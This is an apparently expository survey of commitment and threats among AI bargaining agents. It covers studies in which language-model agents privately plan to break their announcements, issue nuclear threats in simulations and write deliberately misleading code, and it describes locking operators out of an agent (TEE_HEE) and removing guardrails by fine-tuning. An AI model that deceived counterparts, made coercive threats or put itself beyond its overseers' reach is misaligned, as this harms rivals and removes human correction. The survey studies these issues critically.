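DiGiovanni and Clifton prove a folk theorem for such commitments. The agents can reach any feasible outcome in equilibrium if each gets at least as much as it would when the others punish it as hard as they can without revealing their own secrets. Earlier commitment devices that disclosed secrets to everyone could support fewer outcomes, because a player who punished a rival had already revealed its own secrets to that rival.

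Like the folk theorem for program games, this theorem doesn't show which outcome the agents will choose. Country 1 would prefer a deal at 0.6 and country 2 a deal at 0.75, and each could commit to revealing and offering nothing unless it gets the terms it prefers. The theorem also assumes that disclosures can't be false, and DiGiovanni and Clifton say that the systems of the time lacked the abilities it requires.

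Even if the program that reads Country 2's secrets carries out its commitment, the program's owner may copy the location of the weak point for use in a later dispute. To prevent this, the program could run on trusted hardware and prove afterwards that it had deleted the information.

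## Whether language-model agents keep the commitments they announce

Many AI agents now run on language models, which are neural networks trained to write text. Such an agent can announce a commitment by writing it. If nothing enforces the announcement, a rival has to judge whether the agent will keep its word. Economists call announcements like these *cheap talk*, because an agent loses nothing by making or breaking them.

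### Private plans and public announcements

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Lie*, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick. Groups of five agents played the same game for ten rounds. Each round had three stages:

1. Each agent privately wrote down what it intended to do, what it would announce, and how it would react to the others.
2. The agents announced their actions in turn, and each saw the announcements made before its own.
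3. After reading all the announcements, each agent privately chose its action.

The agents then learned what everyone had done and earned, and rated how much they trusted each other. They saw their own ratings again when planning the next round. They were prompted to maximise their own outcome, and breaking an announcement carried no penalty.

The table shows how often agents broke their announcements when all five ran on the same model. The figures in brackets show how many of those breaches were already in the agent's private plan.

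| Game | What each agent decides | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diner's Dilemma | Whether to order a cheap or expensive dish when all split the bill | 97% (100%) | 27% (98%) | 98% (100%) |
| El Farol Bar | Whether to go to a bar that is fun only if fewer than half go | 49% (32%) | 37% (74%) | 99% (100%) |
| Tragedy of the Commons | How many fish to take from a lake that can collapse | 74% (54%) | 54% (89%) | 10% (28%) |
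| Volunteer's Dilemma | Whether to do a job that only one agent needs to do | 29% (4%) | 62% (44%) | 66% (87%) |
| Public Goods | How much to pay into a pool that benefits everyone | 26% (92%) | 20% (92%) | 88% (95%) |
| Weakest Link | How hard to work when the lowest effort sets the reward | 15% (76%) | 0% | 25% (75%) |

No model was consistently honest or dishonest. Llama broke almost every announcement about the bar but only a tenth of those about fishing. Across all the games and models, agents had already planned about four in five breaches privately, and nearly all of them in the three conditions with the most breaches. The main exception was GPT in the Volunteer's Dilemma, where its agents usually planned to do what they announced and then changed course.

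The plans are weaker evidence of intent than they may seem. Shi and colleagues point out that a plan is text the model generated and may not reflect the process that produced its action. The prompt also asked the agent separately what it would do and what it would say, which may have suggested that the two could differ. Each agent then saw its plan again before acting, which may have encouraged it to follow the plan.

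### What the broken announcements did

A breach didn't always hurt the other agents. In the Diner's Dilemma, five diners split the bill equally. The expensive dish gives a diner 10 units of enjoyment and adds 8 to the bill, while the cheap one gives 5 and adds 2. Switching to the expensive dish raises a diner's enjoyment by 5 but her share of the bill by only 1.2, so she is better off switching no matter what the others order. If all five order it, each ends up with a net 2, compared with 3 if all order the cheap dish.

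GPT agents usually announced the cheap dish and ordered the expensive one, and each earned 2. Llama agents did the opposite, announcing the expensive dish and ordering the cheap one, and earned an average of 2.99.

Agents could also become more honest without becoming more cooperative. Claude agents broke every announcement in the first round of this game but only 6 per cent in the second. They mostly stopped claiming that they wouldn't order the expensive dish, but they kept ordering it, so their average payoff stayed at about 2. GPT agents in the same game still broke 92 per cent of their announcements in the last round, although their trust in each other was close to the lowest possible rating.

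The El Farol game is the most like Chicken, since an agent may keep the others away from the bar by convincing them that it will go. Llama agents repeatedly announced that they would go and then stayed home. An agent earns money only by going to the bar when it is uncrowded. When a Claude agent joined four Llama agents and announced first, it earned an average of 7.40 a round while they earned almost nothing, so the Llama agents' announcements clearly did not keep the Claude agent away.

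### When different models meet

Mixed groups also had large gaps in earnings in the Diner's Dilemma. A single Llama agent among four GPT agents earned 0.82 a round when it announced first, while the GPT agents earned 2.37. Among four Claude agents, it earned 0.02 while they earned 2.62. The gaps appeared in the first round and lasted for all ten. Announcing last gave the Llama agent more information, but it earned even less, 0.23 among GPT agents and −0.10 among Claude agents. When a Claude agent joined four GPT agents, all five ordered the expensive dish and earned 2.

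Shi and colleagues attribute the gaps to whether a model treats announcements as binding. On their account, Llama does, so it orders the cheap dish when the others say they will, while GPT and Claude do not and order the expensive dish anyway.

This account fits the GPT groups better than the Claude groups. The payoffs imply that the Claude agents almost always ordered the expensive dish and that the Llama agent ordered the cheap one about half the time. The Claude agents broke only 14 per cent of their announcements when Llama announced first, so they must usually have said they would order the expensive dish. The Llama agent therefore often ordered the cheap dish without any promise to rely on. It may simply have been inclined to do so, as Llama agents were in all-Llama groups.

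When two Llama agents were grouped with three GPT agents, the Llama agents earned 4.38 each, far more than the GPT agents. The paper doesn't explain why the gap reversed. The experiment shows that mixing models can produce large differences in earnings, but it gives much weaker evidence about the cause.

### Believing another party's message or contract

A model that breaks its own announcements might still believe other agents' commitments. *GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gave models 1,535 stories about high-stakes risks, such as an arms race in autonomous weapons, each structured as a simple two-player game. In the main tests, each model played against itself.

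For six of the models, they also added short passages to the stories. In one, the other party had sent a private message stating its intended action. In another, it had signed a binding contract to take that action, with independent monitoring and large penalties. The action was always the one that would contribute to a good outcome for both sides, such as swerving in Chicken. Both the message and the contract were fictitious.

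Without these additions, the models reached the outcome with the highest total payoff 62 per cent of the time. The contract raised this by 3 percentage points, the smallest gain of the five changes that Cobben and colleagues tested. A recommendation from a trusted mediator raised it by 31 points.

In Chicken, the messages and contracts made crashes more common. Both players went straight in 6 per cent of cases without them, 26 per cent with a message and 38 per cent with a contract. A player who is sure that the other will swerve does best to go straight. Because each was told that the other would swerve but neither was bound to, they often crashed.

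The models apparently gave some weight to a bare message and more to a contract. By the same reasoning, a model playing chicken might swerve if told that the other driver had committed to going straight. But the test used promises to cooperate, so it doesn't show whether a model would give way to a threat.

Cobben and colleagues also found that models behaved more selfishly when the stories included explicit payoffs. In the Prisoner's Dilemma and Chicken, including them reduced the share of outcomes with the highest total payoff by about 11 percentage points on average. The prompts in *When Agents Lie* also stated the payoffs, so its agents may have been more selfish than they would be in a dispute described in ordinary language.

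### Threats in simulated nuclear crises

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) studied threats more directly. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear states in 21 games. Each turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its rival's move, and then chose a public signal and a private action. The options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Both sides acted at the same time, and neither saw the other's signal until the turn was over.

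The models' actions matched their signals about 70 per cent of the time overall. The rate was 72 to 75 per cent for Claude and GPT but only 50 per cent for Gemini. Claude's mild actions matched its signals 84 per cent of the time, but when it took more serious actions, it went further than it had signalled in 60 to 70 per cent of cases.

These figures for Claude group moves by the action it took. If Claude threatened a nuclear strike and then did very little, the move would count as a mild action. The figures therefore don't show how often Claude carried out its most serious threats, which limits their use to a rival who has to start from what Claude said.

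Gemini discussed unpredictability as a strategy in 29 per cent of its turns and Claude in 14 per cent, while GPT never did. But the instructions described one of the two leaders as unpredictable and said that he made decisions "with bravado". Playing this leader, Gemini wrote that it projected "an image of unpredictable bravado" while calculating its moves. That may be closer to following a script than to inventing a tactic. Payne replies that each model played both leaders and kept its own style in either role, so the instructions probably weren't the only cause.

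Unpredictability didn't seem to help Gemini much, just as a reputation for madness doesn't seem to help human leaders much. Gemini won 4 of its 12 games against other models, compared with 8 for Claude and 6 for GPT.

GPT's behaviour changed sharply when a game had a deadline. Against other models, it lost all four games without a deadline and won six of the eight with one. In one game with a deadline, it mostly held back for 18 turns. Gemini cited this record and predicted a conventional attack on turn 19, but GPT chose a large nuclear campaign, which the simulation's random accidents turned into all-out war.

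Payne describes this as GPT exploiting its reputation for restraint, but GPT had signalled exactly the campaign it chose. The signal could not work as a threat because Gemini would see it only after the attack.

Threats rarely made the other side back down. After 268 moves at the nuclear level, which included both threats and strikes, the opponent de-escalated only 25 per cent of the time. No model chose any of the eight options for making a concession. The rules probably contributed to this, since the side that took the more aggressive action generally gained territory.

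One game also suggests that believing each other's threats doesn't always prevent escalation. When Claude played itself, each side rated the other as highly credible, but they reached nuclear use by the fourth turn and the game ended on the seventh. Two copies of GPT also rated each other highly, and they played for 40 turns without using a nuclear weapon. Each pairing played only one game, so this is weak evidence about what caused the difference.

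Role-play of this kind can show that models can reason about commitment and credibility and that their actions may differ from their signals, but not how often an agent would carry out a threat when the consequences are real. The models were given descriptions of leaders and crises modelled on the Cold War, and had probably also learned about Schelling and Kahn in training. Payne acknowledges that 21 games are too few for firm statistical conclusions and that newer models may behave differently.

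### Deciding whether to believe a model's threat

None of these experiments directly measured how often a model carries out a threat after the other side refuses. Payne had models state what they would do if their rival crossed a line, but he reports only how opponents rated the models' follow-through. How often agents kept other announcements is therefore indirect evidence of how often they would carry out threats.

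The results are also too varied to support a general answer. In the single-model groups that Shi and colleagues tested, agents followed through on between 1 and 100 per cent of their announcements, depending on the model and the game. To judge an agent's commitment, a rival would need evidence about the same model in a similar dispute. GPT's response to deadlines shows that even a seemingly small difference between disputes might matter.

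An agent's incentives also give some indication of whether it will keep its word. Averaged over the three models, agents broke 13 per cent of their announcements in the Weakest Link game, compared with 74 per cent in the Diner's Dilemma. In the Weakest Link game, an agent that expects the others to match its announced effort gains nothing by choosing a different one. In the Diner's Dilemma, an agent that has promised to order the cheap dish gains by breaking the promise. An agent that would lose a lot by carrying out a threat has a similar reason to break its word, so a rival has good grounds to doubt the threat if nothing enforces it. But Llama's habit of ordering the cheap dish shows that models don't always follow their incentives.

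Even a small chance that an agent will carry out a severe threat can make giving in worthwhile, so an agent that usually breaks its word could still extort a great deal.

Reading the agent's private plan would help a rival more than reading its announcement. In the single-model groups, a rival with access to the plans could have predicted about four in five of the breaches. When a plan differed from the announcement, the agent broke its announcement about 90 per cent of the time. But these agents had been told that nobody else would see their plans, and they might have written something else if they had expected a rival to read them.

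## Binding a language-model agent through prompts, fine-tuning or scaffolds

A rival has little reason to trust a language-model agent's announcement alone, so the agent or its operator has to build in the commitment. They could put it in the prompt, the model's weights or the *scaffold*, which is the ordinary program code that calls the model, selects its input and acts on its output. All of these run on a *host*, the machines that somebody has to own and control.

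Suppose an operator wants its agent to reject any offer below 50. The quickest way is to write the rule into the prompt, but the operator can also delete it in seconds. The operator can show the prompt to a rival, but the rival can't tell whether the model will receive that prompt or another one. The model may also fail to follow the rule. *Trustless Autonomy* (Hu, Liu and Rong, 2025) lists oversensitivity to small nudges among the known weaknesses of language models, so a rival might be able to talk the agent out of following the rule.

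Fine-tuning the model on examples of refusals would put the rule in its weights, where it could affect replies without any instruction in the prompt. But training is never perfectly reliable, and anyone who holds the weights can train the rule away or load an older copy. Hu and colleagues cite research in which a few hours of fine-tuning entirely removed the safety guardrails of an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download. If a company keeps the weights private, the operator also depends on that company. A rival with a copy could test the model but could not find the rule by reading the weights.

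The scaffold could check each offer before the model sees it and reject anything below 50. The model then has no part in the decision, so its reliability doesn't matter. The check may be only a few lines long, which makes it easy for a rival to read, but the operator can rewrite it almost as quickly as a prompt. It also controls only what passes through it, so a model with a separate tool for making payments could use that to accept a bad deal. A rule such as "reject unfair offers" needs judgement, so the model would be part of the decision again.

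Whoever controls the host can usually change the prompt, the scaffold and any weights stored there. Securing the host can stop people from removing a rule, but it doesn't make the model more likely to follow it. A rival normally can't check what is running on someone else's server unless trusted hardware attests to it.

### Installing a surrogate goal

*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) compared prompts, fine-tuning and scaffolds as ways to install a surrogate goal, an added goal that draws threats towards something harmless. The researchers wanted a model to respond to a threat to burn money as it would to a threat to hurt its user.

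GPT-4 generated 101 scenarios, which were then corrected by hand. In one, a fraudulent company wants David, who owns a restaurant, to buy a listing in its directory. In the ordinary version, the company threatens to spread damaging rumours about the restaurant. In the surrogate version, it threatens to burn as much of its own money as it would have spent on spreading the rumours. Each scenario also has a version with a pointless threat, such as spending the money on pineapple pizzas.

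In early trials, some models never gave in to any threat, which would have made the task trivial. Others gave in to pointless threats as often as to ordinary ones. The researchers therefore told the models to ignore threats that wouldn't harm the user and to give in to very effective ones. The results are weak evidence of how models treat threats without such instructions.

They tried four methods:

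- a prompt that explains surrogate goals and asks the model to adopt one
- fine-tuning the model to respond to each surrogate threat as it should respond to the matching ordinary threat
- a scaffold that splits the task into three steps
- the same scaffold, with a model fine-tuned for the second step

The scaffold works as follows:

1. The model decides whether the text contains a threat by someone to burn their own money.
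2. If it does, the model rewrites the text so that it contains the matching ordinary threat.
3. The model responds to the rewritten text, or to the original if it found no such threat.

Each step has its own *context*, the text available to the model while it writes. The third step's context includes the company's threat to spread rumours about David's restaurant but nothing about burning money. If the first two steps worked perfectly, the model would give in exactly as often as it does to ordinary threats.

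A single context would not guarantee this. The model would know that refusing could do David no real harm, so it might refuse more often. The discussion of surrogate goals might also push its answer towards the advice in a game-theory text. Separate contexts deal with one objection to safe Pareto improvements, which is that a delegate who knows the real stakes may reason about them.

### How closely the responses matched

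For each scenario, the researchers sampled 20 answers to estimate how often a model gave in. They compared its response to the surrogate threat after the change with its original response to the ordinary threat. The error is the average over all scenarios of

(p_surrogate, after − p_ordinary, before)²,

where p is the probability of giving in.

Chance would make this error look too large. If a model gave in to both threats exactly half the time, two sets of 20 answers would usually differ, and the squared difference would average 0.025, as much as a real gap of 16 percentage points would produce. The researchers therefore used the spread of the answers to estimate how much chance added, and subtracted it. The corrected estimate can be negative when the real error is close to zero. A real error of 0.001 corresponds to a gap of about 3 percentage points.

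Fine-tuning gave the smallest error, the three-step scaffold gave a slightly larger one, and the simple prompt gave a much larger one. The scaffold did better than the prompt on every model tested.

The comparison between fine-tuning and the scaffold is less reliable. The researchers fine-tuned only GPT-3.5, in April 2024, and it was a very old model by the time the paper appeared. They trained it on about two thirds of the scenarios and tested it on the rest. GPT-3.5 was also bad at running the scaffold, because it refused to translate so many threats that only 55 of the 101 scenarios produced usable answers. The paper therefore has no fair comparison of the two methods on the same model. A newer model might also follow the simple prompt much better.

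A good surrogate goal should not change the model's other behaviour. An agent that cared about burnt money in general might waste its user's resources campaigning against an artwork that involved burning banknotes. The researchers wrote 1,216 further scenarios in which money might burn but nobody was threatening to burn it, and also ran standard tests of knowledge, mathematics, coding and truthfulness.

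| | Simple prompt | Fine-tuning | Three-step scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response to ordinary threats | Changed substantially | Almost unchanged | Almost unchanged |
| Response to pointless threats | Inconsistent across models | Good | Good |
| Change in behaviour when money might burn without a threat | Just over 5 points, or more than 10 without written reasoning | About 9 points | At most 1 to 5 points, depending on the model |
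| Scores on standard tests | Worse for some models | Little or no change | Little or no change |

The scaffold had the fewest side effects because the model received the original text, with no mention of surrogate goals, whenever the first step found no surrogate threat. The simple prompt made Claude 3 Opus much worse on some tests, apparently because it refused more questions, but GPT-4's scores showed no similar drop.

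If the agent gives in to the surrogate threat even slightly less often than to the ordinary one, a threatener may go back to threatening real harm. Oesterheld and colleagues discuss one remedy, which is to make the agent slightly less willing to give in to ordinary threats. But some threateners may not notice the surrogate goal, and they would then face a more stubborn agent and carry out real threats more often.

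The study tests whether the models show the behaviour, not whether a rival could verify it. No threatener took part, and the models could only give in or refuse. A rival could read the scaffold and test it on scenarios of the rival's choosing, a check that would be harder with fine-tuned weights alone. But the operator could remove the scaffold's first two steps as soon as a surrogate threat arrived, and the model would then ignore the threat as pointless.

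### Models that write programs for each other

An agent could also write its commitment as a short program and let its rival read that instead of its weights. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) explains why weights are unsuitable. A network that took another network's weights as input would have to be enormous, and the other network would have to grow in turn to take in the first one's weights. Weights also describe behaviour poorly, because rearranging a network's hidden units reorders its weights without changing what it does. Code is much shorter, and language models have been trained on a lot of it.

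In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) tested how well models read such programs. They gave models 239 programs that people had written for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and asked them to predict whether each would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. OpenAI's o4-mini did best, with 88.0 per cent correct after they had removed comments and replaced the names of the strategies. It still got 84.2 per cent when they replaced nearly every name in the code with a random string, so it wasn't just recognising famous strategies by name. Programs that made random choices were harder to predict.

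An agent that misreads one program in eight could easily get into a clash, although newer models would probably do better. A bargainer also has the harder task of working out how the rival's program will respond to its own, when its own program may in turn depend on what the rival's does. The rival may also have written its code to mislead.

In a second experiment, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner had agents based on the model Kimi K2 write programs to play each other. Some agents were told to maximise their score cooperatively and without deception, some could deceive their opponent, and some were told only to maximise their score. The games were the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and a Coin Game, in which a player gains 1 point for picking up any coin, but the opponent loses 2 if the coin is the opponent's colour.

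All three types generally did best against cooperative agents. Deceptive and self-interested agents exploited the cooperative ones only moderately, and the deceptive agents did not earn much more than their opponents. When these payoffs were used to simulate populations in which successful types spread, self-interested agents took over in the Coin Game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a population could settle on either cooperative or deceptive agents.

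Deceptive agents were the only type that often wrote code mainly to mislead. In one Coin Game, such an agent planned a program that would predict the opponent's next step and choose the best reply. It also planned to use bland function names and add a decoy function that looked like a simple rule. The finished program had the bland names but no decoy. A careful reader could still have worked out what the program did from its code.

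In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each of these programs bound the agent that wrote it for only one ten-round game. The agent then read the opponent's last program and could rewrite its own without penalty. Fear of retaliation in the next game may therefore explain much of the cooperation. The programs analysed the opponent's code most in the first game and much less afterwards, when they relied instead on the opponent's past moves.

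A smaller test addressed the problem that two slightly different CliqueBots defect against each other. Pairs of DeepSeek-V3 agents independently wrote programs meant to cooperate with similar code, even if it wasn't identical. Across ten games of 20 rounds, the programs cooperated in 85.5 per cent of their moves. After a round of mutual cooperation, they cooperated again 305 times out of 306. These results are encouraging, but the instructions also suggested tit for tat, which copies the opponent's last move, as a fallback. Two programs that played only tit for tat would have cooperated every time without comparing any code.

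Lin and colleagues used o4-mini to write the best response to another agent's program. One program stayed fixed while the model revised the other, using the payoffs and any error messages. The programs then switched roles. In three simple games, the agents quickly reached the best outcome. In a harder task, where two agents had to meet to collect food, the results were unstable and worsened in later stages.

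Neither player had any reason to threaten the other, because both had the same payoff in the simple games and the food task was fully cooperative. The method might do badly against a threat. The program Extort attacks any target that won't pay, so an agent that always writes the best response to its rival's code would write a program that pays.

### Locking out the operator

A program is a weak commitment if its operator can rewrite it at any time. In 2024, the AI developer Nous Research and people from Flashbots, a blockchain research organisation, tried to lock themselves out of an agent called TEE_HEE. Flashbots' *The MEV Letter* describes the agent as having exclusive control of its Twitter and Ethereum accounts.

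Nous Research's *setting your pet rock free* points out that developers can't prove they have forgotten a password. The team therefore had trusted hardware replace the passwords it knew:

1. The team gave the program on the hardware the passwords to an email account and a Twitter account.
2. The program checked that nobody could recover the email account by other means, then changed its password to one generated inside the hardware.
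3. It changed the Twitter password in the same way and linked the account to the secured email address. It also removed phone numbers, connected apps and open sessions.
4. The hardware signed a statement that contained a fingerprint of the software and the name of the Twitter account.

The program could produce this statement only after it had taken over the account. Anyone could therefore check that the team no longer had access by comparing the fingerprint with the published code. The Ethereum wallet was simpler, because the hardware generated the key itself and never released it.

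The lockout had deliberate limits. Seven days after launch, the program revealed the credentials so that the team could recover the account. The team could also unplug the machine at any time. The hardware verified the scaffold but not the language model that wrote the posts, which the agent queried through an outside service, OpenRouter. The team trusted OpenRouter to run the right model.

An off switch undermines a threat if the agent has to act to carry it out. Unplugging the machine would stop an agent that had threatened to publish a damaging file, for example. But if a smart contract were set to destroy shared funds unless the agent signed a message every day, unplugging the machine would trigger the destruction, because the agent could no longer sign.

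Others have built similar systems. Marlin's *X Account encumbrance with Twitter Agent Service* describes an account that its original user can no longer access or recover. Hu and colleagues, who interviewed developers, founders and experts, report that people have deployed thousands of agents that combine language models with blockchains or trusted hardware. They note that if an agent relies on a hosted model, the model's provider can also stop it by banning the agent's account or withdrawing the model. Running an open-weight model on trusted hardware would prevent this.

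It would also remove a way to stop the agent when it goes wrong. Hu and colleagues warn that locking an agent away from outside interference may increase the harm if its decisions are flawed or someone hacks it. Kahn had the same objection to the doomsday machine. A time limit like TEE_HEE's is a reasonable compromise for a dispute that will end within the week, but if the threat had no earlier deadline, a rival could wait for the time limit to expire.

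### Proving which model is running

TEE_HEE's reliance on OpenRouter illustrates a wider problem, which is that a provider can change what it runs without its customers noticing. *FlashProve-Next* (2026) lists ways a provider can save money by doing this, such as using a smaller model, less precise weights or a cheaper system prompt. An operator could also secretly replace a committed model just before it was due to carry out its threat.

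Cryptography can prove that a particular model produced an answer, but *Committed SAE-Feature Traces for Audited-Session Substitution Detection in Hosted LLMs* (2026) puts the overhead of such proofs at 1,000 to 10,000 times. An earlier method with less overhead collected evidence only after the provider had answered the user, so a dishonest provider could serve users with one model and auditors with another. The paper proposes that the provider commit to a record of the model's internal activity as it serves each request, which adds at most 2.1 per cent overhead in its tests. *FlashProve-Next* aims for a proof that anyone could check on an ordinary processor without learning the weights. The proof would show that the provider has a valid record of the computation, but not which machine did the work.

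Other methods need only the model's replies. *API-TAIL* (2026) looks for replies that would be unusual for the claimed model. When a provider used a different model for 10 per cent of requests, the method detected this at least 69 per cent of the time in 13 of 16 settings. Its false-alarm rate was at most 6.9 per cent on each of 26 honest services. This helps a customer who sends many requests, but a threat may depend on a single decision, and a substitution cannot be detected from any single reply.

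A rival may also have nothing to compare the replies with. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) identifies a model from at most a few hundred words or word fragments, but the auditor needs access to a trusted copy of the model. Such copies exist for popular models but probably not for a negotiator that a company has fine-tuned privately. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) relies instead on a trusted auditor with secret test material, whom both sides would have to accept.

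Trusted hardware is probably the best fit for two bargaining agents, because it can cover the model and its scaffold together. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (2026), a survey of secure hardware for AI agents, describes a system called Omega in which agents send each other proof of their full software configuration, including the base model, any small sets of added weights and the tools they can use. *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) argues that attestation should cover an agent's capabilities as well as the hardware it runs on.

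With such an attestation, a rival that had run trials on a copy would know that the same model was in charge of the real negotiation. The rival still wouldn't know whether the operator had set up a second system elsewhere to call off the threat.
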